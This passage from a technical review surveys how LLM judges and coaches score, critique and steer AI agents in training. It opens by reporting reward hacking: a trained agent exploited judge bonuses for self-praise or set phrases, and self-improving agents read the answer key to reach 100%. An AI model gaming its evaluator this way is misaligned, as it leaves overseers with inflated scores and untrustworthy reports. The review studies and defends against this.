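Reward hacking happens when training increases the bias part while true quality stays the same or falls. Normally nobody can observe these parts separately, so the team built a test that makes this possible. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a particular feature, such as self-praise. The agent trains on the sum, while the researchers also track the score without the bonus.

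The agent was Qwen3-4B and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. In six of eight runs, the agent learned to exploit the bonus, and the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The table gives the results for training on instruction-following tasks, with accuracy on a separate test.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began at step | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 27.3% |
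| A particular format | 301 | 27.3% |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7% |
| No bonus | – | 33.3% |
| Untrained agent | – | 31.7% |

The three bonuses that the agent exploited all left it worse than before training. It tended to discover a bonus sooner when good answers already had the rewarded feature, because ordinary training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. A judge's most dangerous bias may therefore be towards something that usually accompanies good work. At the refund desk, careful agents often write "I have confirmed that you are eligible". If the judge gives credit for that sentence, an agent can learn to write it without running the check.

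These biases were artificial and large, and the answers were single replies. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes similar failures in agents that improve themselves. One agent's score rose because its wording shifted toward what the judge scored highly, while its precision in finding defects didn't change. In other runs, agents read the answer key and scored 100% on six sets of tests, where runs that didn't read it had scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The developers noticed because one test case was impossible to pass.

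A judge can also ruin training even if it does well in ordinary tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges that read coding agents' full records and estimate the probability that the bug is fixed. When the judges picked the best of several runs, they raised the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When their scores were used as training rewards, one judge produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

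Choosing a coach for reinforcement learning by how well it picks the best run is risky, because picking requires only that a good run gets the top score, while reinforcement learning uses every score. The judge that failed was worse at separating good runs from bad ones across the whole range, and its probabilities were less reliable. If a judge gives 0.9 to runs that succeed only 60% of the time, the agent gets too much credit for them.

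### Defences

The simplest defence is to keep a reliable outcome in the reward. Shum and colleagues gave a solved bug 1 plus the judge's score, an unfinished run −0.5 plus the score, and any other failure just the score. The score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed run can't earn a higher reward than a solved one. They used the better-calibrated judge to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model from 2025. The trained model fixed 54.8% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when it trained on test results alone. With the judge alone, the agent improved quickly at first but ended up weaker than with both. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, an agent trained by a poorly calibrated judge scored 15%, half the score of one trained on test results alone.

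Even when the reward includes the outcome, the judge's mistakes count in full in groups where every attempt fails. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes Posterior-GRPO, which avoids this problem by counting the process score only when the code works. As a result, the agent again learns nothing when all its attempts fail. The method suits the refund desk, where the agent usually pays the right amount and the main task is to separate careful successes from careless ones, but not tasks that the agent almost never completes.

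TraceLift's uplift is a stronger safeguard where developers have the resources for it, because the judge's approval earns a reward only if the reasoning measurably helps. Han and colleagues also checked whether the planner was increasing its rewards by writing more. Its reasoning averaged 136 tokens late in training, compared with 166 for the planner trained on outcomes alone.

Developers can also make the judge harder to fool. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes ProRe, in which the judge checks the state of the live environment by having tasks carried out there. WebRL trains the judge on the agent's current runs, which include any new tricks the agent has found. In SmartSnap, the agent collects screenshots as evidence for a smaller judge. Judging then takes less compute, but the agent chooses what the judge sees. The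 survey lists keeping a judge reliable while an agent trains against it for a long time as an open problem.

Lessons avoid some of this pressure because the agent imitates a teacher instead of maximising a score. But if the coach is biased towards flattery, its lessons will recommend flattery, and Ye and colleagues accept that their method can't correct a biased coach. Whatever the method, developers need a measure of quality that isn't used in training, such as deterministic checks on a sample of runs and a few test cases that an agent can't pass without cheating. If the judge's scores keep rising while that measure stays flat, developers should stop training and read the runs.

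## Feedback given while the agent is working

A coach can also give feedback during a run. In Fan and colleagues' study, the agent received critiques only after finishing an attempt. Feedback during a run can stop a mistake before it reaches the customer, but it can also disrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

### Five options

Suppose the refund agent has read the policy and now calls `issue_refund` without checking eligibility. The coach has five options.

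| Option | At the refund desk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | The refund goes through. | Any mistake stands. |
| Add a hint | A note in the agent's context points out that nobody has confirmed eligibility. | The note may distract an agent that was doing fine. |
| Undo the last action | The system restores the earlier state and the agent tries again. | This is impossible once the money has left the shop. |
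| Refuse the conclusion | The agent tries to finish, and the coach sends it back to work. | The agent may go round in circles. |
| Wait and choose | Several attempts finish and the coach picks the best. | The shop pays for several runs and needs a test copy of its systems. |

### Recoveries and disruptions

Stepping in pays if the coach rescues more runs than it ruins. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, describe this balance with three rates, which they get by running the same tasks with and without the coach:

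- The failure rate p is the share of tasks that the agent fails alone.
- The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that become successes with the coach.
- The disruption rate d is the share of the agent's successes that become failures with the coach.

The change in the success rate is then:

Δ = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d).

Their worked case is Qwen-3-8B on the household tasks of ALFWorld. In a pilot with 50 tasks, p was 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. These percentages fit 150 runs, three of each task:

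| | Fails with the coach | Succeeds with the coach |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone (134) | 118 | 16 |
| Succeeds alone (16) | 9 | 7 |

The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. The agent's failure rate is 89%, so the coach should help. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points, which matches the measured gain of 4.7 apart from rounding. The coach ruined more than half of the agent's successes, but the net effect was still positive because the agent succeeded only 11% of the time without it.

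If the same agent fails only 40% of its tasks, with r and d unchanged, its success rate changes by 0.40 × 0.12 − 0.60 × 0.56, or −0.288. It falls from 60% to about 31%.

The formula restates the four counts in the table, so it always holds for the runs that produced them. It becomes a prediction when someone applies the rates to new runs. In the full test of 202 tasks, the agent working alone failed 94% of the time, and the pilot's rates imply a gain of 8 points. Undoing actions, the best method in the pilot, gained only 1 or 2 points.

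r and d aren't fixed properties of an agent. An agent that completes a hard task one time in ten will usually fail on the try after a success, with or without a coach, and the comparison counts that failure as a disruption. A fairer estimate would subtract the changes seen when the agent runs twice without a coach. The 40% example is only an illustration, since an agent that succeeds more reliably would probably have a lower d.

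### Three agents on three benchmarks

The coach in these experiments had only 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. Its AUROC (the same measure as the ROC-AUC in MAPPA's rubric) was 0.94, so it usually ranked steps from failing runs as riskier than steps from successful ones.

If the predicted risk of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the action or let it stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per run. Both methods ran with and without a correction for overconfidence in the coach's probabilities, making four versions. The table shows success rates for the best and worst versions. The questions in HotPotQA require facts from several articles.

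| Benchmark and agent | Alone | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
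| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even the best version's effect ranged from −30 to +2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is statistically significant but smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect. The drop in MiniMax-M2.1's score is far too large to be due to chance.

On HotPotQA, the agents often gave the correct answer immediately. Asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen-3-8B correctly answered "gweilo" in its first step. After three interventions, it gave Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong. Vasudev and colleagues trace every loss to interventions in the first two steps of runs that were already right. MiniMax-M2.1 responded to interventions by searching more, which triggered further interventions until it ran out of steps. The share of questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%,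 enough to account for its whole decline.

They therefore recommend never intervening before the third step. That seems right for short questions, but on ALFWorld, waiting until later in the run to intervene removed Qwen-3-8B's entire gain.

The coach was much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests, although the paper's title refers to "accurate failure prediction". In one repetition on HotPotQA, it used all three interventions on 78 of the 100 questions. The agent alone failed only 42, so the coach must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a model raises at a particular cut-off, and this AUROC was calculated on steps from only 21 tasks. In the same comparison, the agent's success rate was 51% with this coach and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random.

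Better predictions alone would have helped only modestly. If the coach had undone actions only in runs that were going to fail, d would have been zero and the gain would have been p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this maximum gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA. Letting the agent finish twice and always choosing the better run would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points, using roughly twice the compute. However, this requires a reliable way to identify the better run. When one of two runs had succeeded and the other had failed, the same small coach picked the right one in only 9 of 19 cases.

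### Was the message too thin?

This coach's warning contained only a prediction that the action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider. An agent can't tell from that what is wrong, or whether anything is. The low ceiling may therefore apply only to warnings and undoing actions, and a critique that explains the mistake could rescue many more runs.

Vasudev and colleagues tried to test this by having the agent's own model write an explanation whenever the coach raised an alarm. Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% with the plain warning to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without the coach. MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%.

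This is a weak test of reasoned critiques. The model had to explain a failure that a much smaller model had predicted, often wrongly. The published template for these messages also contains no diagnosis, only an instruction to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request for a different approach. The experiment suggests that a more forceful false alarm can do more damage, but it doesn't show what a correct and specific critique would do.

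### Steering software agents

*Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests fuller feedback on agents that fix bugs. Every 5 or 10 steps, a coach reads the run so far and its own earlier advice. It checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a failed command, and writes one or two sentences of guidance for each error it finds. The coach may not write code or commands. Late in the run, the agent gets a reminder to submit its work before its 150 steps run out.

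Small coaches were trained in two stages. First, they learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6. Then the 4-billion-parameter coach wrote ten critiques at a time, a judge picked the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and training made critiques like the best one more likely. The agents didn't change. The table gives the share of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified that each agent fixed.

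| Agent | Alone | Untrained 4B coach | Trained 4B coach | Claude Opus 4.6 as coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | – |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | – |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | – |

The trained coach raised the scores of all six agents by 5.6 to 14.4 points, although most of them were much larger than the coach. Each figure is the better result from two settings for how often the coach steps in, which slightly inflates the gains but can't explain their size. The untrained coach did much worse with the same prompt, so the content of the advice mattered. An untrained 8-billion-parameter coach flagged almost nothing except a failure to verify the work, and nearly a fifth of its outputs contained commands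 it had invented.

In one successful case, an agent's editing command kept inserting duplicates of a method. The coach pointed out the repetition and the poor choice of tool, and told the agent to rewrite the section instead. With this feedback, the agent fixed the bug.

Coaching can also save money. Qwen3-Next-80B with a trained 8-billion-parameter coach cost $0.03 per bug, compared with $0.08 without the coach, because it needed fewer steps. But with Claude Opus 4.6 as the coach, Qwen3-32B's cost rose from $0.05 to $0.28.

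The team also compared guidance with detailed critiques that could include code. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coach, detailed critiques raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 26.8% to 40.6%. But the agent often copied the coach's code. In 23 of 50 sampled bugs, more than 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from the coach, compared with one bug under the guidance-only prompt. When the coach does that much of the agent's work, a developer might as well give it the task directly.

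Gandhi and colleagues conclude that training the small coaches on guidance alone works better than training them on detailed critiques. The difference was only six bugs out of 500 for one agent and three for the other, which could easily be chance. The better argument for guidance is that a small coach is unlikely to write a correct patch for a larger agent.

The 12 error types build on *When Agents go Astray* (2025), an earlier project on correcting software agents during their runs.

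### A reviewer that runs its own checks

A coach that reads only the agent's trajectory will miss errors that don't show up in it. In one data-science task, an agent had to recognise spoken commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". It submitted a valid file, and nothing in the trajectory indicated an error.

Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPRA*, built a coach that noticed the agent's predicted probabilities were identical for every clip, found the wrong path in the code and told the agent how to fix it. The coach, which they call a process reward agent, has its own terminal. It can read the agent's files and write small programs to test them, but it can't change the files. It searches the trajectory when it needs to, instead of receiving hundreds of steps at once.

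The coach uses 19 rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 derived 17 of them by comparing strong and weak runs on the same tasks, and the team wrote the other two. At each review, the coach scores every rubric for its relevance at that stage and the probability that the agent has satisfied it. The agent sees only rubrics with a relevance of at least 0.5 and a probability below 0.6. An earlier version also reported rubrics the agent had satisfied, and the agent's next action was much the same whether or not the report contained a failure.

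For each failed rubric, the coach's message gives the rubric's definition, describes the problem and the numbers the coach measured, and suggests a fix. In its next step, the agent must either act on each point or explain why it doesn't apply yet. The coach reviews the work again when the agent tries to finish. If the work fails, the agent gets one more round to improve it.

The coach can add, change or retire rubrics as it learns about a task, but it may add one only after running a check for it. Across four sets of runs, it added 177 rubrics, changed one and retired none.

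The agent was Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, and the coach was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent made five attempts at each of 38 easier and 54 harder Kaggle competitions. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile of its best attempt, where higher is better and an invalid submission counts as zero.

| Setup | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original software, files deleted between attempts | 44.5 | 21.3 |
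| New software, files kept between attempts | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| New software with DataPRM as coach | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| New software with AdaPRA, unable to run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| New software with AdaPRA, fixed rubrics | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| New software with full AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The headline gains of 24.5 and 14.8 points include the effect of the new software. The coach itself added 8.2 points on the easier tasks and 10.6 on the harder ones, both clearly more than chance would explain. Letting the coach run code added 6.0 and 4.3 points, though the second gain could be due to chance. Adaptive rubrics added 1.7 and 4.3 points, and only the second gain is statistically significant. That fits their purpose, because harder tasks have more pitfalls that general rubrics don't cover.

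The agent's results also varied with how often the coach reviewed its work. With one attempt per easier task, the agent reached the 48.4th percentile without a coach, the 52.7th with a review every 5 turns, the 56.4th with one every 10, and the 49.9th with one every 20. Frequent reviews may interrupt the agent too much and rare ones may come too late, but differences this small need to be confirmed with repeat runs.

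Agents acted on some kinds of feedback far more than others. On the harder tasks with fixed rubrics, they fixed 54% of the flagged problems within the same attempt. The share was 83% for faults in the submission file, but only 16% for a lack of variety in the models tried. A measured fault with a clear remedy is easier to act on than advice to explore more widely.

Adaptive rubrics can also do harm. In a task on predicting the strength of concrete, the coach added a rule that the spread of the predictions must be at least 80% of the spread of the true values. For a well-calibrated model with this agent's typical error of 12.1 and a true spread of 16.4, the expected ratio is √(1 − (12.1/16.4)²), or about 68%. The agent followed the advice and its error increased slightly. The attempt that later reached the 90.6th percentile also failed the rule, which the coach never removed.

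Cost is the main practical objection. On the harder tasks, the coach accounted for 75% of a run's cost, so the same money would buy roughly four times as many attempts without it. Naik and colleagues didn't test whether 20 uncoached attempts would do as well as five coached ones.

### Refusing to let the agent finish

*Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (Zhuo and Liu, 2026) tested a coach for an agent that reads a software project and writes conclusions about it, for example about its architecture. The agent runs on GPT-4.1. After each step, a panel of judges reports on the run so far. The coach then lets the agent continue (pass), adds advice to the tool's result (hint), or sends back an attempted conclusion with an explanation (reject).

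In 24 coached runs, the agent took 2.5 times as many steps and opened 3.4 times as many files as it did alone. Its conclusions got worse. Model judges scored how well the code supported each conclusion, and the typical score fell from between 0.85 and 0.95 to about 0.68. Early in the run, the agent behaved much as it did without a coach. Most of the extra steps came later, when the coach repeatedly refused to let it finish.

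These results are less certain than those for bug fixing, because there were no tests to show whether a conclusion was right. But they suggest that when a coach can refuse answers without limit, an agent that doesn't know how to satisfy it may keep rewording its answer instead of looking for better evidence. AdaPRA avoids this by allowing only one extra round and naming the fault.

### Difficulty, agent or advice

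Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement between these studies. The agents that Gandhi and colleagues coached failed 78–97% of their tasks without a coach, so most outcomes could only improve. On HotPotQA, agents failed only 30–43% of the questions. By the formula, a coach that rescues half of all failures would help an agent with a 90% failure rate even if it ruined every success. With a 10% failure rate, the same coach would do net harm if it ruined more than 5.6% of the successes.

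The effect of interventions also depends on the agent. Without the correction for overconfidence, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 received similar numbers of interventions, about 2.5 and 2.8 per task. On HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 lost at most 3 points and MiniMax-M2.1 lost at least 26. General ability doesn't explain this difference, since MiniMax-M2.1 did better than GLM-4.7 on GAIA when working alone.

The best evidence that the content of feedback matters is the comparison with DataPRM in the AdaPRA results. Both coaches run code, but DataPRM judges whether each step is correct and doesn't use rubrics. On the easier tasks, they reviewed the same agent equally often and sent feedback in the same way, yet the agent's percentile rose by 8.2 points with AdaPRA and fell by 6.2 with DataPRM. Task difficulty and the choice of agent can't explain this difference, but the strength of the coach could, because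 DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters and AdaPRA's coach, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is far more capable.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to coach one agent on both easy and hard tasks and step in at the same moments each time. They would send a bare warning, a critique from a small model or a critique from a strong one, and would also run the agent repeatedly without coaching to measure how much results vary by chance. Including an agent that already succeeds at most of its tasks would be especially useful, because none of these studies coached one as strong as the best models of late 2026.

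Until then, developers should follow Vasudev and colleagues' advice to run a pilot with their own agent and tasks before switching a coach on. They suggest 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's. But they estimate that reliably detecting a 5-point change takes about 300 runs, so a small pilot can't confirm a modest gain.

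## Whether written critiques are correct and useful

AdaPRA helped an agent that DataPRM hindered, so the content of a coach's advice probably matters. But advice can help or fail to help whether or not its diagnosis is correct, so developers need to measure correctness and usefulness separately.

### Six ways a critique can fail

A good critique identifies a real flaw, points to the step where it occurred, and focuses on the most damaging problem. Its score matches its text, and the agent can act on its advice. The table shows how a critique can fall short, using the example of the agent that skipped the eligibility check and so refunded the full €80 without deducting an €8 restocking fee.

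| Failure | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw doesn't exist | "You never looked up the order." | Check each named flaw against the record |
| The flaw is in the wrong place | "The mistake is in your policy lookup." | Compare the step named with the step known to be faulty |
| The flaw doesn't matter | "You should have greeted her by name." | Grade its severity, or fix it and see whether anything improves |
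| The main flaw is missing | A critique that covers only the tone of the reply | Count how many known flaws the critique names |
| The text and score disagree | "A serious breach of procedure", with 9 out of 10 | Ask a second model whether the named flaws justify the score |
| The agent can't follow the advice | "Ask the warehouse first", when no tool reaches the warehouse | Let the agent retry with and without the advice |

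Several of these measures need a list of known flaws and a rule for matching critiques to it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to compare the errors a judge reported in a mathematical proof with those expert referees found. GPT-5.5 first reduces each known error to one sentence about the specific defect, such as a missing condition. A reported error counts only if it identifies the same defect, so a vague complaint about the right paragraph does not count.

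An error in a proof can make many of the later steps look wrong too. Under the matching rules in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), complaints about steps after the first fatal error count as false only if the text of the proof doesn't support them. Critiques of agent records need a similar rule, because a wrong refund can make an otherwise good reply to the customer untrue.

Locating a flaw is harder than detecting it. GPA's tool-calling judge, for example, detected 97% of tool-calling errors but located only 41%.

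*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. To deal with flaws that don't matter, the system separates critical errors from gaps in justification. Based on impressions from long use rather than counts, the paper reports that the system's judge seldom missed a critical error but sometimes flagged gaps where mathematicians wouldn't see any. A later step reviews the judge's report to filter out false complaints.

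A check on critiques can also miss errors that the judge overlooked. The prompt for checking judges in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) covers whether the flaws a judge named are real and whether the score matches them, but it excludes everything the judge accepted as correct. A judge that overlooks a fatal error and reports no flaws would pass this check, so developers have to measure missed flaws separately.

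### Rectangles in a dodecagon

One of MAPPA's published critiques, about the geometry solver that scored 0.8, contains a bad diagnosis that is easy to overlook. The audit below is new and isn't part of Li and colleagues' work.

The problem is not printed, but it is almost certainly the one in Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME II Problems/Problem 15*. Both involve counting rectangles in a regular dodecagon (12-sided polygon) and include drawing code for an example rectangle whose diagonals aren't perpendicular. MAPPA's training problems also came from AIME contests up to 2024.

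The task is to count the rectangles whose sides all lie on sides or diagonals of the dodecagon. A rectangle's corners can be anywhere these lines cross. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) restates the problem to make this explicit, and the answer is still 315.

The coach, Gemini 2.5 Flash, based its critique on a different problem. It praised the agent's early idea that the diagonals of a rectangle inscribed in a circle must be diameters of that circle, calling this "the correct path to the solution". But the idea applies only to rectangles with all four corners on the circle, and therefore at corners of the dodecagon. The dodecagon has six such diameters, and any two of them give one rectangle, so this approach finds 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 rectangles and misses the other 300.

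| Claim in the critique | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An inscribed rectangle's diagonals are diameters | True, but few of the rectangles here are inscribed |
| This idea is the correct path | False, since it finds 15 of 315 |
| The two diameters needn't be perpendicular | True, since only 3 of the 15 pairs are |
| The agent tested its assumption on the example and rightly dropped it | Plausible, since the example's diagonals cross at 30° |
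| Switching to perpendicular sides made the task much more complex | True, but the problem requires it |
| The main failure was not going back to diameters | False |

*2024 AIME II Problem 15*, a worked solution from the teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, reaches 315 by counting pairs of parallel lines in perpendicular directions. One of the solutions listed by Art of Problem Solving does the same. So the coach blamed the agent for its best decision, which was to use this method. The coach's critique also left out whatever actually stopped the agent from finishing the count.

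The drawing code is enough to reveal the mistake. It draws a rectangle with its corners on the dodecagon and a line that cuts it in two, which makes the three example rectangles mentioned in the problem. The two smaller ones have corners inside the dodecagon. The coach may have been thinking of a problem from the year before, *2023 AIME II Problem 7*, in which all the rectangles do have their corners on the dodecagon and using diameters is the right approach.

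A consistency check would probably have passed this critique, because both the text and the score are favourable. The score may even be fair, since the agent switched to a suitable method but didn't finish. MAPPA trains only on scores, so the bad advice never reached the agent. In a system that shows critiques to the agent, the advice could have turned a sound but unfinished attempt into a confident answer of 15. The coach might have noticed the mistake if it had seen the right answer, but MAPPA supplies that only for the last agent's last action. One critique isn't enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen, though Li and colleagues chose this one to illustrate how good the coach's feedback is.

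### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Critiques that invent flaws were already a known problem in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to critique code, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the code contained natural mistakes made by a language model, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code.

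OpenAI built its critic, CriticGPT, on GPT-4. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people who reviewed code with its help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT also found errors in ChatGPT training data that human annotators had rated "flawless". SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it found errors in 24% of this data and that human reviewers later confirmed them.

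But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Preference figures such as the 63% don't show whether a critique is correct, because a reader may prefer a thorough critique without checking every item in it.

An automated coach usually has no human partner to discard its invented bugs. The obvious substitute is a second model.

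### Right scores for invented reasons

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of mathematical proofs and identified a loophole in the natural way of rewarding it. The judge lists the issues in a proof and then gives a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already given the same proof a score s, and the judge's reward depended on how close it came:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

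Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it omits a case. A judge that gives it 0 earns the full reward whether it names the missing case or reports an algebra mistake that isn't there.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the judge's written analyses and trained a second model on those ratings. It checks whether the named issues exist and whether they justify the score. The judge's reward then became a product:

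R = R_format · R_score · R_meta

R_format is 1 if the output has the required form, and R_meta is the second model's rating. If the critique with the invented algebra mistake is rated 0, the judge's reward is 0, even if its score is right.

The average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate as before, so equally accurate scores can come with critiques of different quality. The size of the improvement is less certain because the judge was trained to get high ratings from the same model that measured the improvement. Expert ratings would be a better test.

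Shao and colleagues also argue that checking whether a reported flaw is real is easier than finding one. They used this to label new proofs automatically. They generated several analyses of each proof and accepted one that reported a flaw only if most of several checks confirmed it. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

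*CAPE* (2025) uses a second model to filter the issues that judges report. It reports that judges invented issues 19% of the time without the filter and 4% with it. The lower rate alone isn't enough to recommend a filter, because the filter may also remove real issues. If 81 of 100 reported issues are real, a filter could reach about 4% by keeping all 81 and three invented ones, or by keeping only 40 real ones and one or two invented ones. The second filter would make the critiques more accurate but much less complete.

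Most of these measurements concern proofs, where experts can usually settle whether a flaw exists. The evidence on agents' work is more scattered but shows the same kinds of failure. Two of the results come from small models: Mohammadi's step-checking judge gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected, and nearly a fifth of the outputs from Gandhi and colleagues' untrained 8-billion-parameter coach contained invented commands. The GPA judges, running on Claude Sonnet 4, missed only 14 of 281 known errors, but nobody counted how many flaws they reported in sound steps.

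### Rewarding advice that works

Another approach is to ignore whether a critique is true and reward the coach if the agent then succeeds. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning*, do this with an agent whose weights stay fixed. The agent attempts a task x and produces a record y. The coach reads both and writes notes e. The agent then attempts a task z with the notes in its prompt, and a program V checks the new attempt y′:

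r(z, e) = V(z, y′)

The reward is 1 if the new attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. In the main version, z is the same task as x. The coach writes eight sets of notes for each attempt by the agent, and GRPO trains it to make the notes that led to success more likely.

The table gives success rates on mathematics problems and two text games. In FrozenLake, the player crosses a small grid without stepping into a hole, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The game instructions omit some rules. In every row, the coach started as a copy of the agent.

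| Agent and task | One attempt | Second attempt after rereading the first | With untrained coach | With trained coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake | 7.4% | 36.5% | 23.4% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 3.8% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 61.4% | 54.3% | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 67.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.9% | 82.9% |

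In the games, the untrained coach's notes helped the agent less than rereading its own first attempt did, but after training, the coach's notes helped more than rereading. In mathematics, training the coach added only 1.0 to 4.2 points, and the untrained coach already produced most of the improvement over a single attempt.

Extra computation also explains part of the gain in mathematics. When Chen and colleagues doubled the limit on the agents' output instead of coaching them, Qwen3-1.7B reached 67.9%, the same as with the trained coach, and Qwen3-4B reached 77.0%. Repeated coaching did better, with the two agents reaching 71.0% and 82.6% after nine rounds of notes.

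One published set of notes for FrozenLake helps explain the large gain there. It lists the positions of both holes and gives the full route: down, down, right, right. The equivalent at the refund desk would be "refund €72". The agent only has to copy the answer, so the notes are useful on this map but useless on any other.

Chen and colleagues therefore also tried a reward that discourages such notes. The agent uses the notes on a set P of other tasks, and the coach receives the average result:

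r = (1/|P|) · Σ r(z, e), summed over the tasks z in P

In both games, notes produced this way transferred much better to new maps. But the published example of a general note recommends going down, right, right and down on the false grounds that this path "avoids obstacles". On the map from the other published example, the path runs into a hole.

The false advice could still help. An agent that followed it blindly would win about 32% of the time, compared with 7.4% for Qwen3-1.7B on its own. The grid has nine squares, with the start and the goal in opposite corners, so there are 21 ways to place two holes. Two of these block every route. The recommended path is safe on 6 of the other 19 maps, and the 32% estimate assumes that all 19 are equally likely.

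### Rewarding corrections and penalising damage

In Chen and colleagues' method, a coach earns the same for notes that rescue a failing agent as for notes that merely leave a successful one alone. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCrit*, reward the change instead. Their agent decides whether a social media post with a picture is sarcastic. It drafts an answer, a critic comments on the reasoning, and the agent answers again. The critic's reward for useful feedback is:

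- +1 if the draft was wrong and the revision is right
- −1 if the revision changed the answer and is wrong
- 0 in all other cases

The critic also earns a reward for giving high scores to correct drafts and low scores to incorrect ones, and another for using the correct format. Both models started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read images. The table gives F1 scores on two versions of a Twitter dataset, and every row uses the same agent.

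| Revision | Cleaned dataset | Original dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 78.4 |
| Agent revises without feedback | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| With the critic before reinforcement learning | 81.5 | 79.4 |
| With the critic after reinforcement learning | 83.1 | 80.7 |

Revising without feedback made the agent worse, so a second attempt alone can't explain the improvement. The comparison between the two critics is less fair, because the agent had trained on feedback from the later one. When Xu and colleagues removed the reward for useful feedback, F1 fell by only 0.5 on the cleaned dataset and 1.3 on the original. On posts from Reddit, which the models hadn't trained on, revision lowered F1 from 84.8 to 83.7.

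The task also makes it easy for a critique to be useful even when it is wrong about the agent's reasoning. There are only two possible answers, so an agent that rejects its draft answer can only switch to the other one. A critic that correctly guessed the answer was wrong could therefore earn +1 even if it invented a flaw in the agent's reading of the picture. The same reward would be a stricter test in the refund example, where an agent that learns only that €80 is wrong still has to work out that the correct amount is €72.

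### Training the agent to use feedback

Advice can also fail because the agent doesn't know what to do with it. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, therefore train the critic and the agent together. They describe the problem as having two levels. The critic, with weights φ, chooses its feedback in anticipation of how the agent, with weights θ, will learn to use it:

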